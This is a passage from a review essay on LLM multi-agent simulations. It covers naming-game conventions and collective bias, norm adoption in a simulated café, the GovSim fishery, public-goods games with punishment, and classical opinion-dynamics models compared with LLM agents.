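| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

They call this collective bias. The result for Claude is weak evidence of it, because forty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8 per cent of the time. The Llama results are far too lopsided to be chance.

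The bias comes from how agents respond to their first few rounds. Suppose four Llama 3.1 agents choose letters at the rates that Flint Ashery and colleagues measured. In round 1, Ann and Cy choose Q while their partners, Bo and Di, choose M, so both pairs fail. After one failure, an agent nearly always switches to its partner's letter, so in round 2 Ann and Cy choose M, and Bo and Di choose Q. If Ann meets Di and Cy meets Bo, both pairs fail again.

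Agents that always copied their partner after a failure and repeated their letter after a success would never agree. A mismatch would swap two letters, a match would change nothing, and the group would always have two of each. After two failures, however, Llama 3.1 doesn't treat the letters alike. With Ann's record (Q, then M) it chose M 54.9 per cent of the time, and with Bo's (M, then Q) it chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. The probability that all four agents choose M in round 3 is therefore

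$$0.549^2 \times 0.848^2 \approx 0.22,$$

whereas the probability that all four choose Q is $0.451^2 \times 0.152^2 \approx 0.005$. Once M is ahead, agents meet it more often in successful rounds and keep using it. Instruction tuning doesn't seem to be the cause, because a version of Llama 3.1 without it also developed a preference by its second round.

The group's next study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), used socially meaningful words instead of letters. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory. Five remembered rounds allow $4^5 = 1{,}024$ full memories, so they could store all the probabilities and simulate large groups without calling the model again. Interaction sometimes strengthened an agent's initial preference, sometimes created one and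 sometimes reversed it. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents of four models had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his", while groups of Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B settled on "her".

Larger groups were more predictable. As groups grew, the share of GPT-4o groups that chose "African" over "White" rose from 63 per cent to 100 per cent. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. In a large group, the model's responses therefore determine which word wins, and early luck hardly matters. The preference still arises through interaction, since it can't be predicted from a single agent's first choice.

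### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how stable a convention is. They started each group with every agent remembering only successful rounds with one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always use the other letter. The table gives the smallest minority that converted the whole group.

| Model | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
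|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none needed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

With the Llama models, M was harder to overturn than Q, as expected from the models' preference for M. Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents. The Llama 3 figures aren't fully comparable with the others, because the groups were larger, the agents remembered three rounds instead of five, and each condition was run three times instead of ten.

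### Comparison with human groups

The design closely follows experiments with people. Bin Tareaf (2026) summarises the two main results in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In 2015, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli showed that people in a naming game develop a shared name by meeting in pairs, without seeing the rest of the group. In 2018, Centola and colleagues found that a committed minority could overturn an established name once it made up 21 to 25 per cent of the group.

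Like human groups, LLM groups form conventions and can give way to a minority, but the size of minority needed doesn't match. Claude's 21 per cent is at the edge of the human range, but the other figures run from zero to 67 per cent. Bin Tareaf found the same mismatch in twelve smaller open models. Seven had a measurable tipping point, which was 20 per cent for two and at least 30 per cent for five, all outside the human range. In two other models, no minority of up to 40 per cent succeeded. The test used only a few minority sizes, so a result of 20 per cent may not differ much from the human figure, but 30 or 40 per cent does.

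Flint Ashery and colleagues call for tests of collective bias with people. Human groups may plausibly show less of it, because people have different quirks that may partly cancel out, while the quirks shared by twenty-four copies of a model add up over many meetings.

People may also understand the game differently from LLMs. In their reply to critics, Flint Ashery and colleagues mention that several participants in the 2015 experiment guessed partway through that their partner had changed. The researchers also showed the rules to several LLMs and asked whether the game involved one other player or a whole population. Every answer was one other player, as the prompt implies.

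### Did the agents recall the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that interaction produced the agreement. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified the setup as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that everyone would converge. GPT-4.1, for instance, predicted that players would "lock in" to their first successful choice.

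Barrie and Törnberg argue that a model that knows the published findings on this kind of game may be reproducing them, and that its choices would look the same as those of agents working out a convention. Replacing the letters with strange symbols wouldn't solve this problem, because the model could still recognise the structure of the game.

They also object that the simulation code includes the classical rule that a matched pair keeps only the matched word, which makes later matches more likely. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the rule is a standard part of the game, and that what needs explaining is how pairs that have agreed on different words all end up with the same one. The measured choices also weaken the objection, because Llama 3.1's own behaviour largely reproduces the rule's effect. With one remembered success and both letters on offer, it repeated the successful letter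 99.4 per cent of the time.

Their best argument against data leakage as the explanation is that following the recalled advice wouldn't produce the result. If every agent kept its first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. Copying the partner after each failure doesn't help either, as the example with Ann and Bo showed. Agents can agree only if they respond to what they meet over several rounds.

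They also argue that an agent following a script that ends in agreement on one letter should ignore a few dissenters, yet whole groups changed letters when faced with committed minorities. This rules out a script that fixes the outcome, but the agents could still be recalling a rule of thumb, such as "use whatever your partners have been using lately". Agents with that rule would form conventions and would also change letters when the minority was large enough.

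Their third piece of evidence is the Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned Q on their own. These groups count against recall, because the textbook advice would be to stay with Q. But they support a different conclusion from the one drawn, because they had agreed on Q and still ended on M, so the outcome followed the model's preference rather than the group's history.

Part of the dispute is about the word "emergent". Flint Ashery and colleagues use it for any group-wide agreement that arises from local interactions without a central authority. That definition applies even if the agents got their local rules from a textbook. Barrie and Törnberg ask whether LLMs organise themselves as human populations do, so the source of the rules matters a great deal to their question. They acknowledge a similar problem with human participants, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the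 textbook outcome in coordination games.

### Tests from 2026

Bin Tareaf ran the naming game with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five rounds. Ten of the twelve models formed conventions. In five of those ten, the first twenty pairings all matched on the first name in the list, although random choices would match one time in ten. This looked like retrieval, because most of those agents had no previous experience of the game.

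Another possible cause was that all the agents saw the names in the same order, and the software replaced unreadable replies with the first name. Bin Tareaf therefore gave each agent its own shuffled list. The five models still all settled on the same name, but they now took 75 to 129 pairings, compared with 50, the earliest point at which the software could detect a convention. A sixth model, Qwen2.5-7B, took at least 14 times as long as before and failed to agree in one run out of three. So the agents did have to negotiate, but a shared preference for certain names helped them agree sooner. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the beginning, and their groups started with few matches.

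A model's ability to name the experiment when asked didn't predict how it behaved, so the fact that an agent recognises the game is weak evidence that it is using its knowledge of the game.

Bin Tareaf also reversed the payoffs and rewarded agents for choosing different names. This comes close to the novel game that Barrie and Törnberg asked for, since the familiar result no longer earns points. Convention formation "is not reversed when the payoffs reward mismatching", which Bin Tareaf counts as a sign of robustness. But it is also evidence that the conventions don't come from the payoffs, because agents that agree in order to earn points should stop when agreeing loses them points. Agents that keep agreeing are following a habit, either of the model or from its training text. All twelve models could run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models may respond to the payoffs better.

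De Nobili and colleagues removed nearly everything a model could recognise from its prompt, including any mention of a game, partner or reward. What remains is a list of words and a yes-or-no question about whether to add another. Groups of 150 agents running on small Llama, Mistral and Phi models reached agreement, except for Phi at the lowest temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), which hadn't agreed by the end of the simulation.

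This makes recall of the experiment an unlikely explanation, but the code did much of the work. Whenever the listener answered yes, the software deleted all of both agents' other words. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the listener says yes to a word already on its list, and $\phi$ the probability that it says yes to a new one. For two competing words in a large group, De Nobili and colleagues calculate that the group moves towards agreement if

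$$3\pi - 2\phi - 1 > 0.$$

A listener that never accepts new words needs to accept familiar ones only a little over a third of the time. If it answers at random, $\pi$ and $\phi$ are equal and the left side is $\pi - 1$, which is never positive. The model therefore has to distinguish familiar words from new ones, but it doesn't have to do so accurately.

Groups that combine different models provide another kind of evidence, because their members have different preferences. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in naming games with models from seven families, the stronger model's convention takes over. Agents running on the weaker model give up the name their own model would have settled on, so they must be responding to their partners. The paper's proposed explanation is that language models repeat the majority choice in their memory, and that larger models do so more firmly.

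### What would settle the question

Agents may settle on the same name because each was already likely to choose it, because they converged on it through their meetings, or because they followed something from the training text. These explanations need to be separated.

The first is the easiest to test. As Liu and colleagues did with cooperation, researchers should check what agents do before they have observed one another. They should report how often agents match on their first move, with shuffled lists and meaningless names. They could also run a control group in which each agent gets the usual five-round record, but with random choices in place of its partners' real ones. If these agents agreed as often as those with true records, interaction would have contributed nothing to the agreement.

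Another test is to vary where the group starts. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) does this for opinions and plots a group's final average against its initial average. A slope near 1 means that the members averaged their views, and a slope near 0 means that they ended up at the model's own view wherever they began. In a naming experiment, researchers could give 60 per cent of the agents early successes with Q in some groups and with M in others, then see which name each group adopts. If every group adopted M, the early successes would have made no difference. Because large groups are more predictable, the test should cover several group sizes.

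Recall is harder to exclude, since almost any text about people contains examples of them copying what works. Barrie and Törnberg think the problem can't be solved without strict control over the training data. Researchers could train two small models on the same text, but remove everything about coordination games and experiments on conventions from one model's copy. If both models formed conventions equally fast, and both stopped when matching was no longer rewarded, recall of the published experiments would not explain the result. The models might still have learned from ordinary stories and conversations that using the same words as other people helps, but people learn that from others too.

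## Do LLM agents keep norms that cost them something?

Agents lose nothing by agreeing on a letter in the naming game, but when a norm requires sacrifice, every member of the group has an incentive to break it. LLM agents often cooperate in experiments on such norms, sometimes more than people do. But their cooperation tends to depend less than people's on what others do, and they punish offenders less.

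Researchers use "norm-following" for four different things:

- **Stating a norm:** asked about smoking in a café, the model answers that people shouldn't.
- **Obeying an instruction:** the prompt contains the rule, and the agent keeps it.
- **Adopting a norm:** the agent starts without the rule, picks it up from other agents and then acts on it.
- **Bearing a cost:** the agent gives up something it has been told to value, either to keep the norm or to punish somebody who broke it.

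Models are good at stating norms because their training text is full of them, but Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) note in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* that models have a poorer grasp of norms specific to one culture. A model that can state a norm may still not act on it. In Smallville, for example, agents walked into an occupied bathroom. Sotopia's social-rules score measures behaviour, but staying polite in a short conversation rarely requires an agent to give up much.

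### A café where agents form norms

Ren and colleagues studied adoption. They put ten agents in Smallville's café for two game days, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and gave them conflicting tastes. Carlos Gomez, a poet, smokes and considers loud talk a personal freedom. Tamara Taylor is pregnant and can't stand smoke or noise. Three of the ten, including the mayor, are "norm entrepreneurs", who campaign for their own standards of behaviour. The software adds five steps to the usual Smallville design:

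1. **Creation.** The model reads each entrepreneur's description and writes five personal norms to suit it.
2. **Representation.** The software stores each norm with its wording, an importance rating from 1 to 100, and its type. A descriptive norm records what people usually do, and an injunctive norm what they ought to do. Two switches mark whether the norm is active and valid. The seven ordinary agents start with no stored norms.
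3. **Spreading.** When an agent sees behaviour that conflicts with one of its norms, the model decides whether the agent should speak up. After a conversation, the model looks for a norm in what the listener has heard. It can also find one in an agent's thoughts about what it has seen.
4. **Evaluation.** The model checks that the new norm matches the conversation or thought, isn't a duplicate, has the right type, and doesn't contradict a norm the agent already holds. If it passes, the norm becomes active. When an agent's importance ratings add up to more than 350, the model merges its norms into more general ones.
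5. **Compliance.** The software includes the agent's norms in the prompts that produce its plans and actions.

At 9:00 on the first morning, Tamara saw Carlos smoking in the café and told him that smoking is harmful. He apologised and put out his cigarette, but lit another twelve minutes later. Abigail Chen, one of the entrepreneurs, told him that the café banned smoking, and at 9:17 the rule entered his list of norms. On the second day he smoked outside and reminded another smoker of the rule.

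Ren and colleagues ran the simulation five times. Each run took about a week and cost more than $500. In every run, all ten agents came to accept and follow the norms against smoking indoors and being noisy. Tipping after meals also became a norm in every run, but only towards the end of the second day. Conflicts rose at first, as agents discovered their differences, and then almost disappeared. More than 70 per cent of agents had accepted all three norms within a quarter of a day, but it took nearly three quarters of a day for as many to follow the norms on smoking and noise, and longer for tipping.

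Much of this follows from the prompts. An entrepreneur that notices a violation is told it "SHOULD start a conversation". The listener's prompt has the model identify the conflict and consider whether a norm is needed to prevent it from happening again. None of the four checks tests whether the agent agrees with the norm. Carlos's fondness for smoking doesn't count as a contradiction because it is in his description, not his stored norms. He picked up the rule from other agents, but once it is on his list, the planning prompt tells the model to write a plan that complies with it.

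The prompts also contain two of the norms that emerged. The creation prompt uses a ban on smoking indoors as its example of a norm, and the planning prompt uses "have a lunch and tip after eating" as its example of a plan. Five agents favoured tipping at the start and five opposed it, yet tipping became the norm every time. Ren and colleagues credit the entrepreneurs, two of whom supported tipping. The example in the planning prompt could also explain the result, which a run with a different example would test. They report no control run without the added steps either.

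Thirty people each reviewed one agent's records and rated whether each of the model's outputs made sense given its input. These ratings, which measure believability, averaged 5.63 out of 7. The study shows that a norm can spread through conversation when the software helps it spread. It doesn't show that agents will follow a norm that leaves them worse off, because Carlos loses nothing that the simulation measures when he goes outside to smoke.

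### Five fishermen and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave their agents money to lose. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents share a resource that renews itself, such as the fish in a lake. The prompt tells each fisherman to maximise his long-run income, at $1,000 per ton of fish. A month goes like this:

1. Each agent privately chooses how much to catch. If they want more than the lake holds, the software allocates the fish at random, one unit at a time.
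2. The mayor announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it.
3. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good.

A run lasts at most twelve months. The largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller, when the lake holds $h$ tons, is

$$f(h) = \max\{x : 2(h - x) \ge h\} = \frac{h}{2}.$$

A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. Suppose that in the first month John, Kate, Jack and Emma catch 10 tons each and Luke catches 20. The remaining 40 tons double to 80. Luke has earned $20,000 and the others $10,000 each, but in the second month the lake can supply only 8 tons per agent. If all five go back to catching 10 tons, the stock falls to 60 and then 20, and they empty the lake in the fourth month. They can prevent this by catching only 6 tons each in the second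 month, which leaves 50 tons and refills the lake. Every agent, including Luke, would then catch 4 tons less that month because of Luke's extra catch.

Piatti and colleagues ran fifteen models five times in each of three versions of the game, in which the agents shared a lake, a pasture or a river that their factories polluted. The table shows the models that lasted the full twelve months in at least one run.

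| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |

Eight other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, survived less than two months on average. Many of these failures were probably due to miscalculation. In a separate test, models had to work out the sustainable catch by predicting what the others would do, and accuracy on that test accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in survival time between models. Agents can also divide the catch fairly and still ruin the lake. When Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery simulation in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, five GPT-4o-mini agents each took 20 tons in the first month, which emptied the lake.

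Piatti and colleagues then tried universalisation, the moral habit of asking "What if everybody does that?" They added a note to each agent's memory that if everyone caught more than a certain amount, the fish population would shrink the next month. Survival rose by four months on average. In the reproduction, survival rose from one month to twelve with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and from two to twelve with Llama 3, but two Llama 2 models still failed in the first month.

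The added line also includes the sustainable amount per person, 10 tons, so agents didn't have to calculate it. To find out whether the moral question helps, researchers would have to give some agents only the number and others only the question.

Restraint in GovSim is only partly a sacrifice, because even a selfish fisherman benefits if the lake lasts, provided that the others don't empty it first. Agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more without the discussion phase, so talking helped them to coordinate. It was also their only way to enforce a norm. When Piatti and colleagues introduced a newcomer told to maximise its own profit, the share of GPT-4o runs that lasted twelve months fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In some runs the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

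Curvo and colleagues mixed models to see whether cooperative agents could influence greedy ones. They put four DeepSeek-V3 agents, which can sustain the lake on their own, with one GPT-4o-mini agent. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons promised to keep to 10 after a DeepSeek agent proposed that limit. The mixed groups survived all twelve months. This is better evidence of adoption than the café provides, because the agent had no special module prompting it to look for norms. But a group of only GPT-4o-mini agents empties the lake before its first discussion, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have agreed on a limit by themselves.

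### Newer models and harder sacrifices

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran the fishery with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini but not the most capable models of 2026. Each agent now needs 7 tons a month and drops out permanently if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings. A full lake can sustainably yield 50 tons a month and the five agents need only 35, but only 52.5 per cent of the runs lasted twelve months without anyone starving. The new starvation rule means the result isn't directly comparable with the 2024 figures, but it does show that restraint was still unreliable in smaller and mid-range models.

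In other runs, agents could write laws in Python, test them and vote on them. Survival without starvation rose to 75 per cent, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The effect disappeared when Rehm shrank the lake until it could feed only four agents. A group could then survive by removing a member early, which agents did propose but rarely voted for. Across all the lakes, 17 per cent of proposed laws visibly removed a named agent. Of these, 1.6 per cent passed, compared with 35 per cent of proposed catch limits.

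Here the agent stands to lose as much as the simulation allows, and most agents tried to avoid that loss. In seven of the eight models, agents supported their own laws less often when the preview showed that the law would remove them instead of somebody else. For Qwen 3.5 122B, support fell from 85 to 3 per cent. But this preference isn't stable either. In a test that kept the law and the situation fixed, adding one sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent.

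### Contributing to a common pot

Public-goods games separate the norm from self-interest more cleanly. In the version that Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The software multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If agent $i$ contributes $c_i$, it ends the round with

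$$\pi_i = 20 - c_i + \frac{1.6}{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7} c_j.$$

Each contributed token returns about 0.23 to the agent that gave it, so an agent always earns more in that round by keeping it. But if everyone contributes everything, each gets 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. If six contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider gets 47.4 and the others get 27.4.

People typically contribute about half of their tokens at first and less in later rounds. An important reason is that many people are conditional cooperators, who give if others do and cut back when they see others giving less. Letting players punish free riders can stop the decline. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) summarises the classic experiments, in which punishment by other players sustained cooperation and people chose to move to groups that allowed sanctions.

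Bin Tareaf compared eleven smaller open models with human data. Eight matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same, and one contributed less. In the same environment, a simple program with a rule for conditional cooperation reduced its contributions from 48 to 7 per cent of its tokens, much as people do.

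Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found the same flat or rising pattern in Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The agents gave more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end than when the number of rounds was set. Yet they didn't cut their contributions in an announced last round, when giving could no longer influence anyone. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of cooperation suited to the type of game and keep to it, instead of updating their expectations of the other players.

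The missing decline is a serious error in a simulation of people, because the decline is the main sign that people are responding to one another. An employer or a charity might still welcome such partners.

### Reasoning models and free riding

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had their agents choose in every round between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, each agent had 20 extra tokens it could spend to reward or punish the others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. An agent counts as a free rider in a round if it contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

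| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | – | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

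The four models at the bottom are reasoning models. Three of them did a lot of free riding, and o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero. Its stated reason was the textbook one, that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". One exception was o3-mini at medium effort, which contributed a moderate amount throughout. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini had only one run each. Teo cites another study with the same result, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), which used three cooperation games and three punishment games.

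These models date from 2024 and early 2025. More reasoning doesn't always make agents less cooperative. In Rehm's smallest lake, turning on extended reasoning raised survival without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and agents overfished less. The two results are consistent if reasoning makes a model better at working out which choice benefits it most. Restraint benefits an agent in a fishery that has to last, whereas free riding benefits it in a single round of a public-goods game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which reviews fifteen comparisons of LLMs with people in strategic games, also finds that LLMs are sometimes fairer and more cooperative than people and sometimes closer to the calculated optimum.

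Llama 3.3's agents ended up behaving much like people, but they got there differently. Most people in the 2006 experiment chose the group without sanctions at first and moved to the other group during the game. Llama's agents chose the group with sanctions in 99.6 per cent of all decisions, so they must have started there, without first learning from a bad experience.

### Paying to punish

Punishment is the clearest case of bearing a cost for a norm, because the punisher bears the cost of a benefit that everyone shares. In the example with one free rider, if each of the six contributors spent one token on punishment, the free rider would lose 18 tokens and end up with 29.4, less than the 32 it would have got by contributing. With only five punishers, it would end up with 32.4, slightly more than by contributing. Each contributor is still tempted to leave the punishing to the others, which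 is how the norm collapsed in Axelrod's first model.

People punished more often than they rewarded, and every LLM did the reverse. For the most cooperative models, this is partly because they had few offenders to punish. Every agent in the Llama and GPT-4o groups contributed more than a quarter of its tokens, so their low ratio of punishments to rewards doesn't show that they would tolerate a real free rider. Researchers could test this by adding a scripted player that never contributes.

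Bin Tareaf's models could pay to punish, but the result was the opposite of the human one. According to the paper, costly punishment among them "inverts the institution it models". Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never paid to punish, and they were the only models whose contributions didn't change at all.

Rehm's agents were similarly reluctant to approve harm to a named person. In a controlled comparison, a law to remove a member won approval 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named the member, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Letting voters read the full code didn't close the gap. Exile in this simulation isn't necessarily a punishment, but enforcing a norm, like exiling someone, means doing something unpleasant to a particular person.

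### Learned norms or a cooperative habit?

One explanation for this cooperation is that the models have learned human norms from text, including when those norms apply. The best evidence comes from a variation on GovSim by Curvo and colleagues, in which agents sharing a house had to remove rubbish before it made the house unliveable. The mathematics was equivalent to that of the fishing scenario, but eight of eleven models lasted twelve months in every run, whereas only three did so in the fishery. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. People often use rotas for household chores, and a general habit of being nice wouldn't explain why the agents discussed turns only in the house. The right action may also be more obvious when the task is removing rubbish.

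The other explanation is that instruction tuning makes agents cooperative by default. Teo tested this by comparing tuned models with base models, which have only had the first stage of training. The tuned models contributed more in the first round, and in the second half of the game they still contributed 1.6 tokens more out of 20, or 8 per cent of the possible range. Tuning therefore raises contributions but leaves much of the cooperation unexplained. The cooperative default isn't very robust either. Reasoning models are also trained to be helpful, but three of them were frequent free riders. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) cites an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which changing only the layout of the persona shifted cooperation by 76 percentage points.

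A cooperative default explains most of the public-goods game results better than learned norms do. It fits contributions that stay high whatever the others do, the preference for rewards, and the unwillingness to name a victim. Learned norms better explain the household rota and the agents' realistic first moves. Neither explanation requires an agent to have a norm in Bicchieri's sense, which depends on what people expect others to do and to approve of.

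### Experiments that would separate them

The norms in these studies are nearly all familiar and kind, so agents would accept them under either explanation. An unfamiliar norm would be a better test. In the café, the entrepreneurs could campaign for a rule that customers must turn their cups upside down before they leave, with no example of it in any prompt. If the rule spread as fast as the smoking ban, the agents would be learning from one another. If only the smoking ban spread, they would probably be relying on the model's training.

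An unkind norm would test whether agents are just cooperative by default. For example, the entrepreneurs could insist that nobody talk to customers who arrive late. Agents that learn norms as people do should sometimes adopt this rule, while agents that are merely agreeable should keep talking to latecomers. The norm should be only mildly unkind, because safety training might otherwise lead the model to refuse whatever the other agents did. People do enforce harmful norms, and Ren and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Abbink and colleagues in which peer punishment encouraged this. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that such norms could also arise among agents, but leave the question to later work.

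Researchers could also test for habit by multiplying the pot in the public-goods game by 0.5 instead of 1.6. Seven agents that each contributed 20 tokens would then each get back 10. Contributing would hurt the whole group, so an agent that kept doing it would be following a habit. Researchers could also tell agents separately what the others usually contribute and what the others think people ought to contribute. Both should affect how much an agent with a social norm contributes.

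The strictest test of norm enforcement is a last round in which a bystander sees one player cheat another and can pay to punish the cheat. The bystander has lost nothing and will never meet either player again, so neither revenge nor future profit gives it a reason to pay. Running this test on base and tuned versions of the same model, with people as a comparison, would show whether tuning makes agents less willing to punish.

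## Do LLM agents change their opinions as people do?

LLM agents usually give up their opinions more easily than people do, and groups of them end up closer to agreement. But much of this change comes from agents drifting towards the model's default answer, which they do whether or not anyone argues with them. Comparing only the opinions before and after a discussion therefore doesn't show how much of the change came from other agents' influence.

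### Three classical models of influence

Older agent-based models treat an opinion as a number. Let $x_i(t)$ be person $i$'s support for a plan at round $t$, from 0 to 100. In the model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person takes a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including their own:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is how much $i$ listens to $j$, and each person's weights add up to 1. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an attachment to one's first opinion:

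$$x_i(t+1) = \gamma \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + (1-\gamma)\, x_i(0)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a person's susceptibility to influence, from 0 (never moves) to 1 (the DeGroot model). In bounded-confidence models, people listen only to those who already think much as they do. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's version from 2002 takes the plain average over the set $N_i(t)$ of people whose opinions lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $i$'s own:

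$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in N_i(t)} x_j(t)$$

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal rate the plan to close the high street to cars at 20, 40 and 90. In the first two models, each person gives half the weight to their own current opinion and a quarter to each of the other two. Ada's next opinion in the DeGroot model is $0.5 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 40 + 0.25 \times 90 = 42.5$.

| Model | After one round | In the end |
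|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 42.5, 47.5, 60 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 31, 44, 75 | 33, 44, 73 |
| Bounded confidence, $\varepsilon = 25$ | 30, 30, 90 | 30, 30, 90 |

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* that the DeGroot model ends in consensus under fairly mild conditions, whereas the Friedkin–Johnsen model usually leaves lasting disagreement. Bounded confidence produces clusters, and their number depends on $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 60$, Ben listens to both of the others and draws them together, so all three end at about 48.

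In all of these models, opinions always stay within the group's starting range, here 20 to 90. The models also leave out backlash, in which a person's opinion moves further from that of someone they disagree with.

### Ten agents and a conspiracy theory

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) replaced the formulas with conversation. Ten agents running on GPT-3.5 discussed 15 topics with a known answer, five each from science, history and common sense. Each topic had a true and a false version. For example, "Theory XYZ" was either that global warming is real or that governments had invented it. Each agent's persona included a name, age, gender, ethnicity, education, job, political leaning and initial belief. Two agents started at each of five opinions, from −2 (strongly negative about the theory) to +2 (strongly positive).

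At each of 100 steps, the software picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet about the theory, and the other read it and reported a reaction, which a separate language model converted into a number on the same scale. Both agents added the event to their memories, which were a growing list in some runs and a regularly rewritten summary in others. The prompt included a rule against using outside information, because without it agents sometimes invented such information, for instance by citing imaginary friends.

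The table gives the results with the growing list, averaged over all 15 topics. The agents' opinions started with an average of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1.49.

| Version of the theory | Confirmation bias in the prompt | Final average | Final spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 |
| False | Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
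| True | Weak | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| True | Strong | −0.10 | 1.52 |

With no added bias, the agents moved towards the accepted answer, including those assigned personas that doubted it. When all ten started out convinced that global warming was a hoax, they ended at −1.3. They were slower to endorse a true statement. In that version, ten agents that all started at −2 reached only −1.2. Chuang and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to refute false claims more than to affirm true ones.

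The agents' answers tended towards the truth even in a control condition, where the software asked each agent for its opinion ten times without any interaction. Someone who used such agents to plan a vaccination campaign would see the doubters change their minds and might credit the campaign for a shift that could have happened without it.

To make the agents more stubborn, Chuang and colleagues wrote confirmation bias into the prompt. The strong version told each agent to "only believe information that supports your beliefs" and to dismiss anything else. Opinions then stayed far apart, as they do in older models with a similar rule. This shows that the agents can follow the rule, not that they have the human bias, since the prompt almost guarantees the result. Even so, the instruction didn't fully work. Agents told to dismiss all contrary information still moved from 0 to −0.90 on the false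 theories.

### Measuring influence separately from the default

Yang measured influence directly in five models from 2026. An agent with a fixed opinion of its own reads a neighbour's opinion, given as a number from 0 to 100, and states its updated opinion. The software repeats this with different numbers for the neighbour and everything else unchanged. The coupling gain is the slope of the agent's answers against the neighbour's numbers. If the agent answers 44 when the neighbour is at 20, and 62 when the neighbour is at 80, the gain is

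$$\gamma = \frac{62 - 44}{80 - 20} = 0.3.$$

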